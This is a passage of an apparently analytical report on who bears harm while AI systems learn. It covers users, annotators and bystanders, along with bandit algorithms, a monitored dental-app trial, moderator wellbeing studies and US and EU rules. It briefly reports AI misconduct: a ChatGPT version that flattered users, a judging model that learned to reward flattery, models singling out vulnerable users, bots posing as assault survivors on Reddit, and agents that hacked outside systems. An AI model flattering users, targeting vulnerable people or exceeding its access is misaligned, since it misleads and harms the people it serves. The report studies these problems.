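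The argument that pay justifies the harm fails if the worker doesn't know the risk. Suppose she would want $20,000 to accept a year of depression. If the job gives her a one-in-ten chance of it, she should want at least $2,000 extra. If the recruiter leads her to believe the chance is one in 200, she may settle for $100. Even an honest recruiter would have trouble giving the right figure, because no study has established how often this work makes people ill.

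Lack of alternatives distorts the price in a different way. Two workers may face the same passages and danger, but the one with rent due and no other offer will accept less. Sama's bonus of about $70 a month for explicit content came to roughly $3 a shift. That is one or two cents a passage at the pace workers reported, or under five cents at the pace the company reported. A worker who accepted it may still have been better off than without the job. Her acceptance shows that she needed the money, but it isn't evidence that the amount was fair. This objection supports raising pay rather than banning the work, which would leave her with even fewer options.

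Medical ethicists also worry about paying too much. *The Belmont Report* warns that an excessive reward can improperly influence someone deciding whether to take part. *When money talks*, a survey about clinical trials paying £50, £1,000 or £10,000, found that people who expected more side effects also found the trials more repugnant, whatever the payment. This is evidence about how observers judge such offers, not about whether high pay clouds a participant's judgment. For annotators the worry seems misplaced so far, because lowering the wage would not make an overly dangerous job acceptable to offer.

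A premium also does little for the people who fall ill. Imagine 1,000 annotators, ten of whom develop an illness that costs them $50,000 each in treatment and lost wages. A premium of $500 per worker would cost the employer $500,000 and leave each of the ten $49,500 short. The same money in a fund could cover all ten losses. It is hard to prove that the work caused an illness, though. A fund that didn't require proof would also pay for some illnesses with other causes, but that may be reasonable if it helps reach the people the work did injure.

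A free chatbot doesn't compensate users for being in a test, because people outside the test get the same chatbot free. Volunteers at public red-teaming events get no wage, and pedestrians aren't paid in advance for the risk. The case for hazard pay works best for invited experts, but they least need extra pay to protect them because they can usually turn the work down.

### Sharing the benefits

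*Does Personalized Allocation Make Our Experimental Designs More Fair?* (Picard, 2023) lists the three principles of *The Belmont Report* as respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Respect for persons is the basis for informed consent. Beneficence requires researchers to avoid harm and increase possible benefits. Justice requires that the people who bear the burdens of research share in what it produces, and that researchers not choose subjects merely because they are easy to reach or in no position to refuse.

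This principle often holds for users, because a person who gets the worse version later benefits from what was learned by testing on other people. It does not hold if the same group does most of the exploring, which the Nash split was designed to prevent, or if someone is hurt badly enough to stop using the product.

Annotators fare worse because people who did none of the work share the benefit. A labeler in Nairobi can use the safer chatbot she helped build, but so can an office worker in Boston who labeled nothing. If the finished classifier then replaces the labeler, her employer gains at her expense. Red-teamers who test for prejudice against their own group can expect a more specific benefit, since people like them will encounter less of that prejudice when they use the improved chatbot.

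### Where practice ends and research begins

*The Belmont Report* defines *practice* as an intervention meant solely to help a particular patient, with a reasonable expectation of success, and *research* as an activity that tests a hypothesis to produce general knowledge. The distinction matters because research needs independent review beforehand, while treatment relies mainly on the doctor's professional duty.

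A system that learns continuously serves people and collects data from them at the same time. Every page Spotify builds does both, and only the occasional random draw is clearly for learning. The learning also has no last participant or final result. Linnet Taylor, in an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, traces this to the habit of keeping software in "continual beta", permanently unfinished, so that companies can watch people use it.

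Bird and colleagues argue that experiments run by the software itself raise new ethical questions, partly because some common safeguards are hard to apply to them. A review board needs a plan to assess, and participants need to know what they are joining, but a system that decides every minute whom to experiment on may have no fixed plan. Bird and colleagues consider the matter urgent because large populations depend on these systems, in transportation and healthcare for example, and can't easily avoid them.

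Medical researchers also rely on *equipoise*, uncertainty about which option is better. If doctors have no good reason to prefer either of two drugs, a patient gives up nothing by being assigned one at random. Many A/B tests roughly meet this condition at the start, but exploration often doesn't, because the system picks an option it currently rates as worse for that person.

Yet an adaptive test can harm far fewer people than an even split. Splitting 10,000 users evenly between two options would give 5,000 of them the worse one. Under the formula for least regret, with a gap of 0.5 between the options, a bandit algorithm would give it to about 74. The later members of that group have a better complaint than anyone in the even split, because there was already strong evidence against their option when they were given it. Picard points out that an ordinary randomized trial also gives everyone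 an equal chance by a rule that researchers can explain beforehand, whereas an adaptive trial may be hard to explain and need more personal data.

Uncertainty about how users will rate a model can't justify a test that people have reason to think will be bad for those users. OpenAI may not have known whether users would like HH, a version of ChatGPT, but some of its staff already suspected that it was too flattering. Equipoise doesn't apply to annotators, since nobody expects a shift spent reading about child abuse to be better for them than a shift spent on something else.

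### The alternative of not testing

Objections to experiments can rest on what Michelle Meyer called the "A/B illusion", since making a change without testing it doesn't remove the risk. *Terracotta*, a paper on research in schools, points out that a teacher who tries a new method on a whole class exposes the students to the same risk of worse teaching as a formal trial would, but learns less from it. Likewise, users would have given no more consent if OpenAI had released HH to everybody without a test. In slides for a talk, Meyer (2019) argues that organizations with captive audiences, such as schools and health systems, often have a duty to experiment to find out what their policies do.

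Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, ran 16 studies with 5,873 people to see whether the public judges experiments more harshly than the policies they compare. In the first, participants read about a hospital director who wanted to prevent deadly infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Some read that he had the precautions printed on doctors' badges, others that he put up posters, and others that he randomly assigned patients to one or the other to see which worked better. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the badges averaged 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

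In the four studies where researchers analyzed comments, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1% complained about this when the director or doctor simply imposed a policy. Healthcare workers reacted much as the public did.

Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn reached the opposite conclusion in *Critical condition* (2019). In their six studies, people accepted a company's experiment whenever they accepted every policy in it, even if it involved deception and lacked consent. When they objected to one of the policies, they also objected to the experiment, though less strongly.

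The same three researchers explained the conflict with a dessert. As Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) put it in *Experimentation Aversion*, if 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, each dessert is unacceptable to 30%, but an experiment that might serve either is unacceptable to 60%. Nobody in the example dislikes experiments. The results of Meyer and colleagues in seven other areas show how much this could matter:

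| Subject of the decision | Objected to policy A | Objected to policy B | Sum of A and B | Objected to the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 24.3% | 21.2% |
| Self-driving cars | 11.5% | 19.0% | 30.5% | 28.0% |
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 38.8% | 36.8% |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4% | 9.9% | 19.3% | 16.7% |
| Reducing poverty | 24.0% | 10.7% | 34.7% | 35.0% |
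| Teachers' well-being | 12.1% | 27.8% | 39.9% | 31.7% |
| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 39.5% | 21.9% |

Adding the shares of people who objected to each policy gives the largest share who could have objected to at least one. The share who objected to the test exceeds this sum only once, and only slightly. The sum is probably too high, because some people would object to both policies. Dietvorst and colleagues allowed for this overlap by asking new participants to rate both. They estimated that each person's less-liked policy would get an average rating of 3.44, almost the same as the 3.48 for the tests. They didn't reanalyze the hospital study or a similar one about drugs, but argued that the descriptions of those experiments made the decision-maker look worse for other reasons.

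In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) had 1,955 people rate two policies and a test comparing them. In four of five scenarios, all except self-driving cars, the test scored below even the policy each person liked less. Overall, 24% objected to the test but to neither policy, so the objections can't be explained just by some people disliking one policy and others disliking the other. However, while 44% ranked the test as the worst option, 37% ranked it as the best.

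Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis ran seven more studies and found experiment aversion only when they copied the original study exactly, according to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the other six studies had changed so many things at once that nobody could tell what made the difference. It seems that a sizeable minority objects to experiments as such in some situations, and that how many people object depends heavily on how researchers describe the experiments.

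These objections can discourage open testing. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* reports that Norwegian government agencies found it easier to roll out unproven programs on a large scale than to introduce them gradually enough to study. A company that fears a scandal can likewise skip the test or hide it, and both are worse for users than an open test. A summary of one of Meyer's talks on Rethinking Clinical Trials suggests telling patients that nobody knows which option is better and asking whether they would help find out.

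However, the comparison with untested policies can justify an experiment only when each option would be acceptable by itself. Simonsohn thinks Facebook's mistake was to make people's feeds sadder, and that doing this to everyone without an experiment would have been worse. Few members of r/ChangeMyView would accept a permanent policy of letting bots pose as rape survivors, so the Zurich team can't defend its test as a choice between two acceptable options.

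### What survives for each group

For users, the shared benefit justifies small, routine tests of acceptable options, as long as the company openly says it runs them and the same people don't always get the worse option. A test that could affect someone's mental health or livelihood needs specific consent. Getting that consent is practical. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in early 2025 had volunteered to try new personalities, OpenAI would have had 500,000 testers, though these volunteers might have been less fragile than other users.

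The harm to annotators can be justified only with both consent and pay, because they get no special benefit from the product. It can be justified if they know what kind of material they will see and how much of it, can stop without losing their income, and won't have to bear the cost of any illness the work causes. Many of the jobs that workers in Kenya, India and the United States describe fall well short of these conditions. The value of the finished classifier doesn't justify the harm in those jobs, since the developer could have had the same classifier on fairer terms.

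Red-teamers who choose their subjects and can refuse an assignment have accepted the risk about as fully as anyone can. Consent is a weaker justification for harm to employees who can't refuse, and to members of a targeted group who feel they must volunteer because nobody else on the team would recognize insults aimed at that group.

Bystanders haven't agreed to the risk and get nothing in return, so only the benefit to others can justify it. The risk should therefore be no greater than those people impose on each other in ordinary life. A self-driving test car that is as safe as a careful human driver meets that standard, but one that still can't recognize a wheelchair doesn't, no matter how many lives later versions might save.

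## Ways to reduce the harm and where each one moves it

A company that can't justify a harm that occurs while a model learns can try to reduce it, but most methods also change who bears the remaining harm. For instance, testing on past data relies on people who used the system earlier, and limiting one annotator's hours leaves more passages for another annotator.

### Learning from records and simulations

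A company can often use its own records to estimate how an option would perform, as long as it sometimes chose among options at random. Suppose a news site showed a new layout to a random 1,000 of its 10,000 visitors, and 60 of those 1,000 clicked on something. The site can estimate a click rate of 6% for the layout, and it can use the same records to judge a rule it never tried, such as showing the layout only to people on phones. No new visitor has to see a bad page, but the 1,000 earlier visitors may already have seen one, and the records contain nothing about layouts the site never used.

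HeartSteps, an app that suggests moments to be physically active, shows how earlier users can bear the burden of learning that benefits later ones. According to *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), the first trial only explored, without adapting to the results, and the researchers then used its data to design the learning algorithm for the second trial. Participants in the first trial got suggestions at random moments so that later participants could get better-timed ones.

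Simulated users can fill some of the gaps in the records. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026) describes a simulation of HeartSteps users that was first trained on data from about 1,500 people who wore activity trackers in a national health study, more than ten times as many as in any single HeartSteps trial. None of these people received suggestions, so the researchers could use their data to model how people move during a day, but needed the smaller HeartSteps trials to model how people respond to a suggestion to take a walk.

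The designers of Oralytics, an app that encourages people to brush their teeth, had the same problem. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) says they had brushing data from 32 people over 28 days, but nobody received a message during that time. They could simulate the brushing fairly well, but had to rely partly on experts to estimate the effect of a message.

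Simulated users can reveal a chatbot's faults without harming anyone. Williams and colleagues used them to find that a model trained on feedback would single out vulnerable users. However, simulated users react only in ways that the designers' data or assumptions allow, and if those are wrong, the harm falls on the first real users.

### Staged release and volunteers

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of users and checks the results before giving it to more people. Suppose a new chatbot would harm one in every 1,000 of its million users. Releasing it to everyone would harm about 1,000 people, while stopping after the first 1% would harm about ten, all of them in the group that got it first.

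A staged release works only if the company has a stopping rule that says in advance what evidence of harm will end the release. OpenAI tested its flattering version of ChatGPT on a limited group first, but it saw no reason to stop in the ratings it watched. The harm also has to appear quickly. If a company expands from 1% of users to 10%, then 50%, then everyone at weekly intervals, everyone will have the new version before the first case of a harm that takes a month to develop.

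A staged test can also pick the worse algorithm. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, studied tests in which two recommendation algorithms learn from the same data. If one algorithm explores by trying uncertain options and the other always picks what looks best, the first algorithm's users get the uncertain options, while the second algorithm learns from their results and looks better. If the company then gives everyone the second algorithm, exploration stops and the system can get stuck on a poor option.

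Li and colleagues propose detecting this mistake as the release moves through its stages. If average results across all users get worse as more people move to the apparent winner, the comparison was probably misleading. The check is easy to run, but the company learns of its mistake only by giving more people worse recommendations.

Opt-in testing moves the risk to volunteers, who at least know about it. But volunteers may differ from the people most at risk. Suppose a fault harms only people prone to delusions, who make up 5% of all users but 1% of volunteers. A test on 10,000 volunteers would include 100 such people instead of 500. Fewer people would come to harm during the test, but the company would be more likely to miss the fault and release it to vulnerable people who never volunteered.

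### Conservative bandits

Instead of limiting how many people try a new option, a company can limit how much the trying may cost. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that can't afford to lose more than 10% of its website's revenue at any time while it experiments. It has a default page whose average reward, r₀, it knows well. Write r₁, r₂ and so on for the average reward of the option that each user gets. A conservative bandit must satisfy

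r₁ + r₂ + … + rₜ ≥ (1 − α) × r₀ × t

after every user t, where α is the share the company is willing to lose.

If the default is worth 0.5 per user, α is 0.1 and a new option might be worth nothing, the system can try the new option on the tenth user. The first nine get the default, for a total of 4.5. Even if the tenth gets nothing, the total still equals the floor of 0.9 × 0.5 × 10. Each user who gets the default adds 0.05 to the margin above the floor, and a worthless try removes 0.45. If the new option does well, its worst-case estimate rises and the system can try it more often. With an α of 0.01, the system could not try the new option until the hundredth user.

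Wu and colleagues prove that their algorithm stays above the floor with high probability, and that the caution adds a limited amount to the usual regret. A simpler approach, in which the company saves up a large budget before experimenting, can multiply the regret. Their experiments used artificial problems, so the results don't show how such a system would treat real customers.

The floor protects the running total, which is what the company in the example cares about. It doesn't protect the tenth user, who may get a worthless page. Later users also lose a little, because the system takes longer to find a better option.

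In *Online Certification of Preference-Based Fairness for Personalized Recommender Systems*, Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues apply the floor to each user separately. Their audit occasionally shows a user recommendations meant for someone else, to find out whether the user would prefer them. Throughout the audit, the average quality of that user's recommendations must stay close to what the ordinary system would have provided. A user may therefore get an occasional bad page, but the system can't make up for many bad pages given to one user with good pages given to others. Because the average is taken over each user's own visits, this protection helps only people who come back.

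*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which requires rₜ ≥ (1 − α) × r₀ in every round. In the example, no user could get an option with an average reward below 0.45. Before trying a new option, the system needs some evidence that it is good enough, such as its similarity to options already tried. This rule gives each person the most protection but leaves the system least able to learn about unfamiliar options. It also limits only an option's average reward, so an unlucky user can still get a very bad result.

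### Fiduciary bandits

A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must act in a client's interest. Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2020), in *Fiduciary Bandits*, ask how much a recommender could explore if it had a similar duty to every user. They compare each recommendation with the default, which is what the user would have chosen without the system. Their main rule is

Σⱼ p(j) × E[Xⱼ | h] ≥ E[X₁ | h]

where p(j) is the probability of recommending option j, Xⱼ is its reward, X₁ is the reward of the default, and h is everything the system has learned so far. This allows a lottery that includes a bad option, provided that the lottery as a whole is at least as good as the default. A stricter version requires E[Xⱼ | h] ≥ E[X₁ | h] for every option that has any chance of being recommended. Only the stricter version rules out every option that the system knows to be worse on average.

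In their worked example, the reward of option 1, the default, is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 30, so it averages 15. Option 2 ranges from 0 to 20 and averages 10, and option 3 ranges from 0 to 10 and averages 5. Each option's reward is fixed, and it becomes known once somebody tries the option. The first user has to get option 1.

Suppose the default turns out to be worth 8. The system may now recommend option 2, which is worth 10 on average. The stricter rule forbids option 3. The main rule allows a lottery between options 2 and 3 as long as option 2 has at least a 60% chance, since 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. Whoever draws option 3 can expect only 5, although the default would have given 8. The lottery was fair to that user before the draw, but that may not comfort someone who trusted the recommendation.

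Now suppose option 1 is worth 11. Under both rules, the system can't try anything else, so every user gets 11. But option 2 has a 43% chance of being worth more. If the system tried it once, one user would lose 1 point on average, and the average reward for everyone afterward would rise to about 13.1. With 1,000 later users, avoiding that one user's expected loss of 1 point means forgoing more than 2,100 points in total. The rules move the harm to later users, who won't know that they missed the chance of a better option.

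The share of the possible benefit lost under the main rule depends on the rewards. Bahar and colleagues prove that the rule can lose most of the benefit in the worst case, but in one family of examples it loses no more than an eighth. The rule seems best suited to decisions where a user relies on the system for honest advice and a bad recommendation would do serious harm.

### When users are varied enough

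A *greedy* system never explores on purpose and gives each user whatever looks best, so if the first few readers of an excellent article happen not to click on it, the system may never offer it again.

Raghavan and colleagues found that variety among users can solve this problem. Suppose a music app is used to learn how much people value speed and familiarity in a song. Its best guess might be a fast, unfamiliar song for a runner and a slow, familiar one for a tired commuter. The app can give both listeners its best guess and still learn about both qualities. The researchers prove that, with enough variety of this kind, a greedy system, which always uses its best guess, does almost as well as any algorithm could, apart from factors that grow very slowly with the number of users. The harm that one group's presence can do to another also nearly disappears.

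The proof assumes that rewards depend on the recorded qualities in a simple, additive way that is the same for everyone, and that every quality varies at least slightly from one user to the next. A real app may not meet these conditions. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) works out exactly when a greedy system succeeds in a much wider range of problems. Roughly, it succeeds when the results it collects are enough to show that a poor option is poor, and in those cases almost any sensible algorithm will succeed too. Otherwise, the greedy system's losses can keep growing in proportion to the number of users, and they fall on people whose best option nobody tries.

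Without that variety, an algorithm can steer a minority toward a slightly worse option because the majority keeps trying the other one. Raghavan and colleagues describe drivers who must cross one of two bridges. The majority, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Of the minority, 95% can reach only the bottom bridge and the other 5% can reach either. The algorithm sends the drivers who can reach either bridge to the bottom one, which is slightly worse, when the majority is present, and to the top one when the minority is alone.

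If the top bridge is slightly better, the minority's total regret stays below a fixed amount when the minority is alone, but grows with the square root of the number of drivers when the majority is present. If the bottom bridge is better, the majority's presence helps by the same measure. No algorithm can match the better of these two results in both cases, because the bridges are too similar to tell apart in time.

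This example proves that more data can hurt a group, but it gives no reason to expect the harm to be large. Among a million drivers, only about 2,500 would have a choice, and the bridges would differ by a thousandth of a point, so the total loss could not exceed 2.5 points.

### A health trial with live monitoring

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Oralytics, which combined online learning with the protections of a clinical trial. The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles, who received a phone app and a toothbrush with sensors. Twice a day for 70 days, the algorithm decided whether to send each person a prompt an hour before their usual brushing time. It was updated every Sunday with all participants' results. An ethics board at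 the University of California, Los Angeles, approved the plan and the consent procedure, and the researchers registered the trial publicly.

Because the study was registered, the researchers had to avoid changing the algorithm partway through, so they planned beforehand for failures. Each phone stored a schedule for the full 70 days and would follow it if no new one arrived. If the system could not work out a schedule, it would use the equivalent of a coin toss for each prompt. The service went down for two days in November 2023, affecting 23 participants, and for two more in January 2024, affecting 24. During both outages, the affected phones followed the last schedule they had received.

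*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team watched for problems. They set upper and lower limits on the number of prompts, and staff checked each participant's count every day. The software emailed the engineers about serious faults. A red fault threatened participants' experience or the scientific value of the data, a yellow fault kept the algorithm from learning or personalizing, and a green fault only needed to be recorded for later analysis. By spring 2024 the algorithm had caused no red faults.

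Even so, staff once noticed that only a small fraction of participants had any prompts scheduled. Another part of the software had timed out before the algorithm responded and had sent out blank schedules. Engineers fixed the fault the next business day. The team classed it as green, although it had left some participants without the help the trial was meant to give.

According to what the algorithm learned, prompts seemed to help in the evening when someone had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. They seemed useless in the morning for someone who was already brushing well. To check for false patterns, the researchers reran the trial in a simulation where prompts had no effect in a given situation. This showed that a third apparent pattern, about poor brushers in the morning, was probably due to chance.

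Participants still bore some of the burden of learning. The team always kept the chance of a prompt strictly between 0% and 100% because later analysis needed some randomness, so people sometimes got prompts that the algorithm expected to be useless. A fault also made seven participants' data unusable, so they took part without adding to the results.

The trial is good evidence that ethics review, consent and daily checks are practical for a system that keeps learning. It had no unmonitored comparison group, so it can't show how much harm the checks prevented, and the worst likely outcome was a missed or annoying reminder. A chatbot company would find it harder to choose limits, because staff can easily see when someone gets too many prompts but have no simple count that reveals when a chatbot has become too flattering.

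### Blurred, gray and softened material

Training models on old records doesn't spare workers from harmful material, because somebody had to label those records too. Employers have instead tried to make the material less upsetting to look at.

In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan tested gray and blurred images in real review work at Google. Moderators viewed unaltered images for two weeks, then either gray or blurred ones for two more. Positive feelings rose among 76 moderators given gray images and fell among 37 given blurred ones, who found the blurring frustrating. Neither change affected negative feelings. Everyone saw the unaltered images first, so the gray group may have felt better partly because they expected to.

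Blurring pictures can also make the work less accurate. Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, had crowdworkers sort violent, sexual and harmless pictures. A medium blur that workers couldn't remove reduced accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and a strong one by about 27. When workers could reveal small areas with the mouse, they were about as accurate as people who saw the whole picture. Workers who could adjust the blur with a slider had more positive feelings afterward than those who saw unblurred pictures.

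The most careful evidence is less encouraging. In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 309 people to moderate blurred, gray or unaltered versions of the same 32 pictures. Anxiety rose and mood worsened by about the same amount in all three groups. While reading science articles for five minutes afterward, the blurred group had about 42% more unwanted memories of the pictures than the unaltered group. That difference could be due to chance, but the blurred group also reported putting a lot of effort into imagining the missing details.

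In a second study, 365 people chose their own format. Seven in ten chose unaltered pictures, and those who chose blurred or gray ones did no better. Few participants in either study had worked as moderators, and the session took about half an hour. Blurred or gray pictures could still help a little over months of real work, but employers shouldn't count on it.

Annotators often read text, and *HateBuffer* (2025) modifies hateful text before moderators see it. This may suit someone who only has to decide whether a post is hateful. It would be less useful to an annotator judging whether a message is a real threat, because the answer may depend on the exact words that the software removes.

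Mental techniques have done no better in tests. McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Protection*, asked half of 202 people to imagine bulletproof glass between themselves and the pictures they were moderating. Doing so made no measurable difference to their anxiety, mood or unwanted memories. This is a reason to doubt that a similar technique, the imaginary raincoat that some conflict photographers recommend, would protect red-teamers. McDonough and colleagues also describe an experiment in which experienced moderators' stress and distress increased when they looked at pleasant pictures, such as baby animals, during breaks.

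### Limits, rotation, refusal and counseling

Limits on hours, rotation between tasks and a right to refuse are among the most common recommendations for this work, but there seem to be no published controlled trials of any of them. Their likely effects depend on how harm builds up.

Suppose a developer needs 30,000 readings of violent passages. It can hire 100 workers to read 300 each or, with a lower limit per worker, 200 workers to read 150 each. If every passage adds the same small risk, the total harm is the same and the lower limit only spreads it over more people. If each worker's risk rises with the square of the number of passages, because people wear down, the lower limit halves the total harm. If a single terrible passage can do lasting damage, spreading the work might expose more people who are especially vulnerable. Nobody has shown which pattern is most accurate, although surveys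 that link daily exposure to greater distress make the second pattern at least plausible.

Limiting how severe the material can be has the same problem, since somebody has to read the worst passages. It may also miss people who react badly to milder material. Das and colleagues mention that labeling news articles, a fairly harmless task, gave some annotators nightmares.

The right to refuse protects the worker who uses it but passes the item to a colleague, perhaps one who needs the money more or is more afraid of the manager. To reduce total exposure, the developer has to ask for fewer readings. Instead of having three people read each of the 10,000 passages, it could have two read each one and call in a third only when they disagree. If they disagreed on a fifth of the passages, the number of readings would fall from 30,000 to 22,000.

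Counseling tries to limit the damage from exposure without changing the exposure itself. McDonough and colleagues report that moderators in a three-month resilience program had about the same levels of burnout and trauma symptoms at the end as at the start, while their resilience fell slightly. They might have become worse without the program, but the study as described can't show that. The 18-month study in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* can't show it either, because everyone it followed was using the support program. This lack of evidence is a reason to run better trials, but it doesn't justify withdrawing help, since workers who are already ill need treatment regardless.

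### Replacing people with models

Models can do some of the reading that workers would otherwise do. In AI feedback, a model compares two of a chatbot's answers according to written instructions, and its choice replaces an annotator's rating in the reward signal. In automated red-teaming, one model writes requests meant to provoke harmful answers and another judges whether those requests succeeded.

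These methods could remove much of the exposure, since a model that has learned to recognize threats can judge millions of messages without anyone reading them. But annotators still have to label the first examples, as Das and colleagues point out, and new ones whenever the developer changes its rules. Someone also has to check the model's judgments, or its mistakes will reach users. For example, users may get a chatbot that flatters them because the model judging its replies learned to rate flattery highly.

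Content moderation gives an idea of how much harmful material workers may still see after automated filtering. Automated systems now remove most of the content that breaks platforms' rules, according to Lewitzka and colleagues, but moderators still have to judge roughly 700 to 2,000 less clear-cut violations a day. That figure comes from earlier work and doesn't show how much moderators would have seen without automation. It also may not apply to people who train chatbots.

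Automation can reduce total exposure to severe material while making one person's job much worse. Suppose five workers each judge 200 items a day, and 100 of the 1,000 items are severe, so each worker sees about 20 severe items. A model then takes over 780 of the mild items and 20 of the severe ones. One worker can judge the remaining 200 items, but 80 of them are severe. Total exposure has fallen by a fifth, while the remaining worker sees about four times as many severe items as before.

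Whether automation leaves workers with the worst material depends on which cases the company sends them. When Lewitzka and colleagues tested their pictures in advance, more than 93% of people agreed about the clearest violations. They disagreed much more about pictures such as one of a knife held to someone's neck with no visible wound. If a model sent workers only the doubtful cases, they might see pictures like that one but not the bloodiest ones. But a company may want a person to confirm the most serious cases too, because mistakes about them matter most.

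Automated red-teaming spares people from inventing cruel requests, but it may not reduce how much harmful text they read. A person who makes 100 attempts in a day and succeeds five times reads five harmful answers. If a program makes 10,000 attempts and 2% succeed, a person who reviews every success reads 200, with no failed attempts in between. Developers can avoid this by having people check only a sample.

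| Method | Evidence | Who bears what is left |
|---|---|---|
| Past records and simulated users | Used to design HeartSteps and Oralytics | Earlier users, and the first real users if the simulation is wrong |
| Staged release | Mathematical results; works only if harm appears quickly | The first users to get the new version |
| Opt-in testing | Reasoning only | Volunteers, and vulnerable users if the test misses a fault |
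| Conservative bandits | Proofs and artificial tests | A few users who get a poor option, and later users through slower learning |
| Fiduciary bandits | Proofs | Later users who never get a better option |
| No deliberate exploration | Proofs that assume varied users | People whose best option nobody tries |
| Monitored trial | One trial of 79 people, with no unmonitored group | Participants who consented |
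| Blurred or gray images | Mixed early results, no benefit in two studies from 2026 | The same workers |
| Limits, rotation and refusal | Apparently no controlled trials | Other workers |
| Counseling | No clear benefit in studies without a comparison group | The same workers |
| AI feedback and automated red-teaming | Large potential savings, but moderators still judge many unclear cases | People who label the first examples or check results, and users if the checks fail |

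## Whether learning-time harm needs its own rules

No country appears to have a law specifically about learning-time harm. Laws about research, products and work determine whether a company has to monitor a test or limit what a labeler reads. As of early December 2026, these laws protect some people who work in the European Union and users in a few kinds of test, but not most chatbot users or most labelers outside Europe.

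### US research rules

The main US rules for research on people, called the Common Rule, put the principles of *The Belmont Report* into practice. A review board must approve a study before it starts, check that the risks are reasonable, and usually ensure that participants give informed consent. But the rules cover only research that a federal agency conducts or pays for, and any other research an institution chooses to include. The Food and Drug Administration has similar rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays. Neither set of rules normally applies to a company that uses its own money to test a new chatbot personality on its customers.

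Facebook's experiment on emotional contagion is an example of this gap. A Cornell University professor helped design it, but Cornell's review board decided that the study was outside its program because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. By contrast, a 2002 Maryland law extends the federal rules to all research on people in the state, whoever pays for it. But the federal definition of research covers only work meant to produce generalizable knowledge, so a company can argue that the law doesn't apply because it only wanted to choose between two versions of a product.

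Annotators and red-teamers usually aren't covered by the rules on human-subjects research, even when the government funds the work. A "human subject" is someone about whom the researcher obtains information, and an annotator who labels a threat supplies information about the threat. Kaushik, Lipton and London discuss this problem in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (2022). Under this definition, a university could need a review board's approval to ask annotators how reading threats makes them feel, but could pay them to read threats all day without it.

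### The EU's AI Act

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and exam marking, and safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, its developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs will return as training data and reinforce the bias. The system needs a new assessment after a substantial change, but not after changes that the developer planned and documented in the first assessment. A hiring tool can therefore keep learning within limits set beforehand without a new assessment.

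These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment, in force since July 27, postponed them, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes. They now start on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, a delay of 16 months, and on August 2, 2028 for regulated products, a delay of 12 months.

The Act's rules on testing in real-world conditions come closest to those for a clinical trial. A developer that wants to try a high-risk system on people before release must submit a plan to the authorities, register the test and normally finish within six months, which can be extended once by up to six more. In most cases participants must give informed consent, and they can leave at any time. The developer must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions about them. A company testing a hiring tool, for example, would have to be able to reconsider an applicant the tool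 had rejected.

The amendment extended this route from the listed uses to AI in regulated products, according to the recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The wider rules apply from August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. For some products with their own safety laws, such as cars and aircraft, each country can decide whether to allow such tests and must set detailed conditions if it does. The Act's consent rules protect people who take part in a test, so a pedestrian who crosses in front of a test car has to rely on the country's conditions and on traffic law.

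Most of the user experiments described above would fall outside these rules, because music apps and general chatbots are not normally high-risk systems. The Act does require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents and to red-team their models, which means testing them by attacking them, but it makes no provision for the health of the people who do this work.

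The AI Act also exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The exemption does not cover real-world testing. The dispute over its scope began with a different problem, AI agents that had hacked outside systems. The European Commission reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and some lawyers argued that the exemption puts such tests outside the Act, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

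The answer will also matter for users, because a company could argue that a version it gives to 1% of its users is still in development. That argument looks weak, since those users receive the version as part of a service already on the market, but companies can make it until a court or the Commission rejects it. Labeling and red-teaming before release seem clearly covered by the exemption, so the workers who do them must rely on labor law.

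### New rules on platform work

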